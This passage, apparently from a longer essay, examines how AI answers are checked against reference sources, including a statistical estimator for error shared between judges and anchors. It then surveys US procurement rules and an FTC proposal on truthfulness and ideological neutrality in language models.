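Reviewers provide an outside check only if their mistakes are independent of the model's. On the first four physics tests, they read an AI-generated draft review along with the question, the answer key and the model's answer. If the AI that wrote the draft made the same mistakes as GPT-5.6-Sol, the reviewers could have picked them up. Where a question had two reviewers, they gave the same verdict 71% of the time, and a third reviewer resolved the rest. But both had read the same draft, so their verdicts were not fully independent of each other either. A comparison with reviewers who hadn't seen the draft would show how much it influenced the verdicts. The protocol for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark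 was more careful in one respect, because reviewers were asked to outline their own approach before they read the reference solution.

Experts can also share mistakes that did not come from AI. A panel of kidney specialists in 2010 would probably have upheld the race adjustment they had learned in training.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to measure this kind of contamination. The model starts from Afrin and Shihab's equation for judges, in which *c* is the error that all the judges share, and adds one for anchors:

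score from anchor *k* = true quality + λₖ × *c* + *u*ₖ

Here *u*ₖ is the anchor's own error, and λₖ measures how much of the judges' common error, *c*, the anchor shares. A clean anchor has λ = 0, and an anchor with λ = 1 shares as much of *c* as the judges do. With at least two judges and two anchors, we can calculate λ from the covariances between their scores. Two judges' scores covary because of quality and *c*, while a judge's and an anchor's scores covary because of quality and the anchor's share of *c*. The calculation fails as λ approaches 1.

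A simpler method is to trust one anchor and use it to check the other. Sunkavalli simulated this with a second anchor whose error had a correlation of 0.5 with *c*. The estimated correlation was 0.502 when the trusted anchor was clean, but −0.002 when the trusted anchor's error had a correlation of 0.6 with *c*, which made the second anchor look clean.

Sunkavalli's method avoids that problem but depends on *c* being the only error the judges and anchors share, which nobody can fully test. If all of them also picked up a mistake from the same textbook, and to the same degree, the mistake would affect every score exactly as true quality does, and the method would count it as quality.

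Some other violations are detectable. If the model holds, every pair of judges should vary together to the same degree. Neither real panel that Sunkavalli tested met this condition. One panel was three people who rated 431 stories, and the other was six language models from different companies. Sunkavalli also gave the language-model panel artificial anchors with correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, and the method estimated them at 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, although no correlation can exceed 1. So the method has yet to work on a real panel, and for now it is safer to find out how an anchor's makers got their information.

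### Questions without an anchor

One CritPt question asks for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions applies. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, and both are correct. No experiment could have settled which energy to give, because the question lacked a definition, which the reviewer added.

Other disputes are about values. Researchers can test whether a medical formula predicts better with a race term, but whether doctors should use such a formula is partly a question of fairness. Records can show what Ohio's abortion law says, but not whether Governor DeWine was right to sign it. An anchor can still narrow these disputes by settling the facts that people cite in them.

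### Who chooses the authority

Most answers will never be checked against outside evidence, so a system needs a default authority, and someone has to choose it. Wikipedia leaves the choice to its editors, who argue in public and whose decisions later editors can reverse. The objections are that the editors come from a narrow group and that their ban on original research excludes some outside evidence, such as an unpublished birth certificate kept by the composer's family.

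Developers already select a model's training text and write its instructions. They know their systems best and can fix a mistake quickly. But outsiders often can't see what they chose, as with xAI's unpublished instructions for Grokipedia. Developers who test their own products also have a conflict of interest. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out that they can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, and calls for independent evaluation.

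Governments can set requirements, at least for the models they buy. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order setting two principles for language models bought by US federal agencies. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

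The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires new contracts for language models to include terms on both principles. It exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance in May.

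The requirements remained in force that autumn. In an October 20 memo, the Pentagon called compliance mandatory and supplied template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has a milder clause that became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. It asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have models prioritise accuracy (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It also lets the government run automated tests for truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time.

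The OMB memo does not specify which reference decides what is true. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for benchmark scores on accuracy, but the physics audit shows how much a faulty answer key or grader can distort those scores.

Hickok supports the aims but objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and asks agencies to change existing contracts only where practicable. A coalition that includes Hickok's organisation warned OMB that Grok violates the order, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its repetition of Holocaust denial talking points, but the administration expanded Grok's use.

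Others worry about how officials will use their discretion. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says people could understand "ideological content" very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says officials could still use GSA's clause to pressure a vendor, though less easily than under earlier drafts. An industry coalition objected to the June draft, arguing that companies supplying someone else's model can't guarantee its neutrality (*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will, 2026).

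A July 2026 proposal by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would apply beyond government purchases. It treats developers as likely to be deceiving consumers if they steer a model towards goals that users don't expect. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that this includes changing outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) objects that the FTC identified no deceived consumer and ignored Supreme Court rulings on free speech. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) argues that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

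Leaving the choice to users avoids a single official authority. It also suits people with different purposes, since a historian may want the guideline that doctors followed in 2010, while a patient needs the current one. Pham Van and Tran's system lets users set π, which gives them some of this control. But users can choose an authority that never contradicts them, and few have the time or expertise to check 100 answers by hand. Developers or libraries could help by publishing the results of such checks for each reference work and subject, along with the checkers' names.
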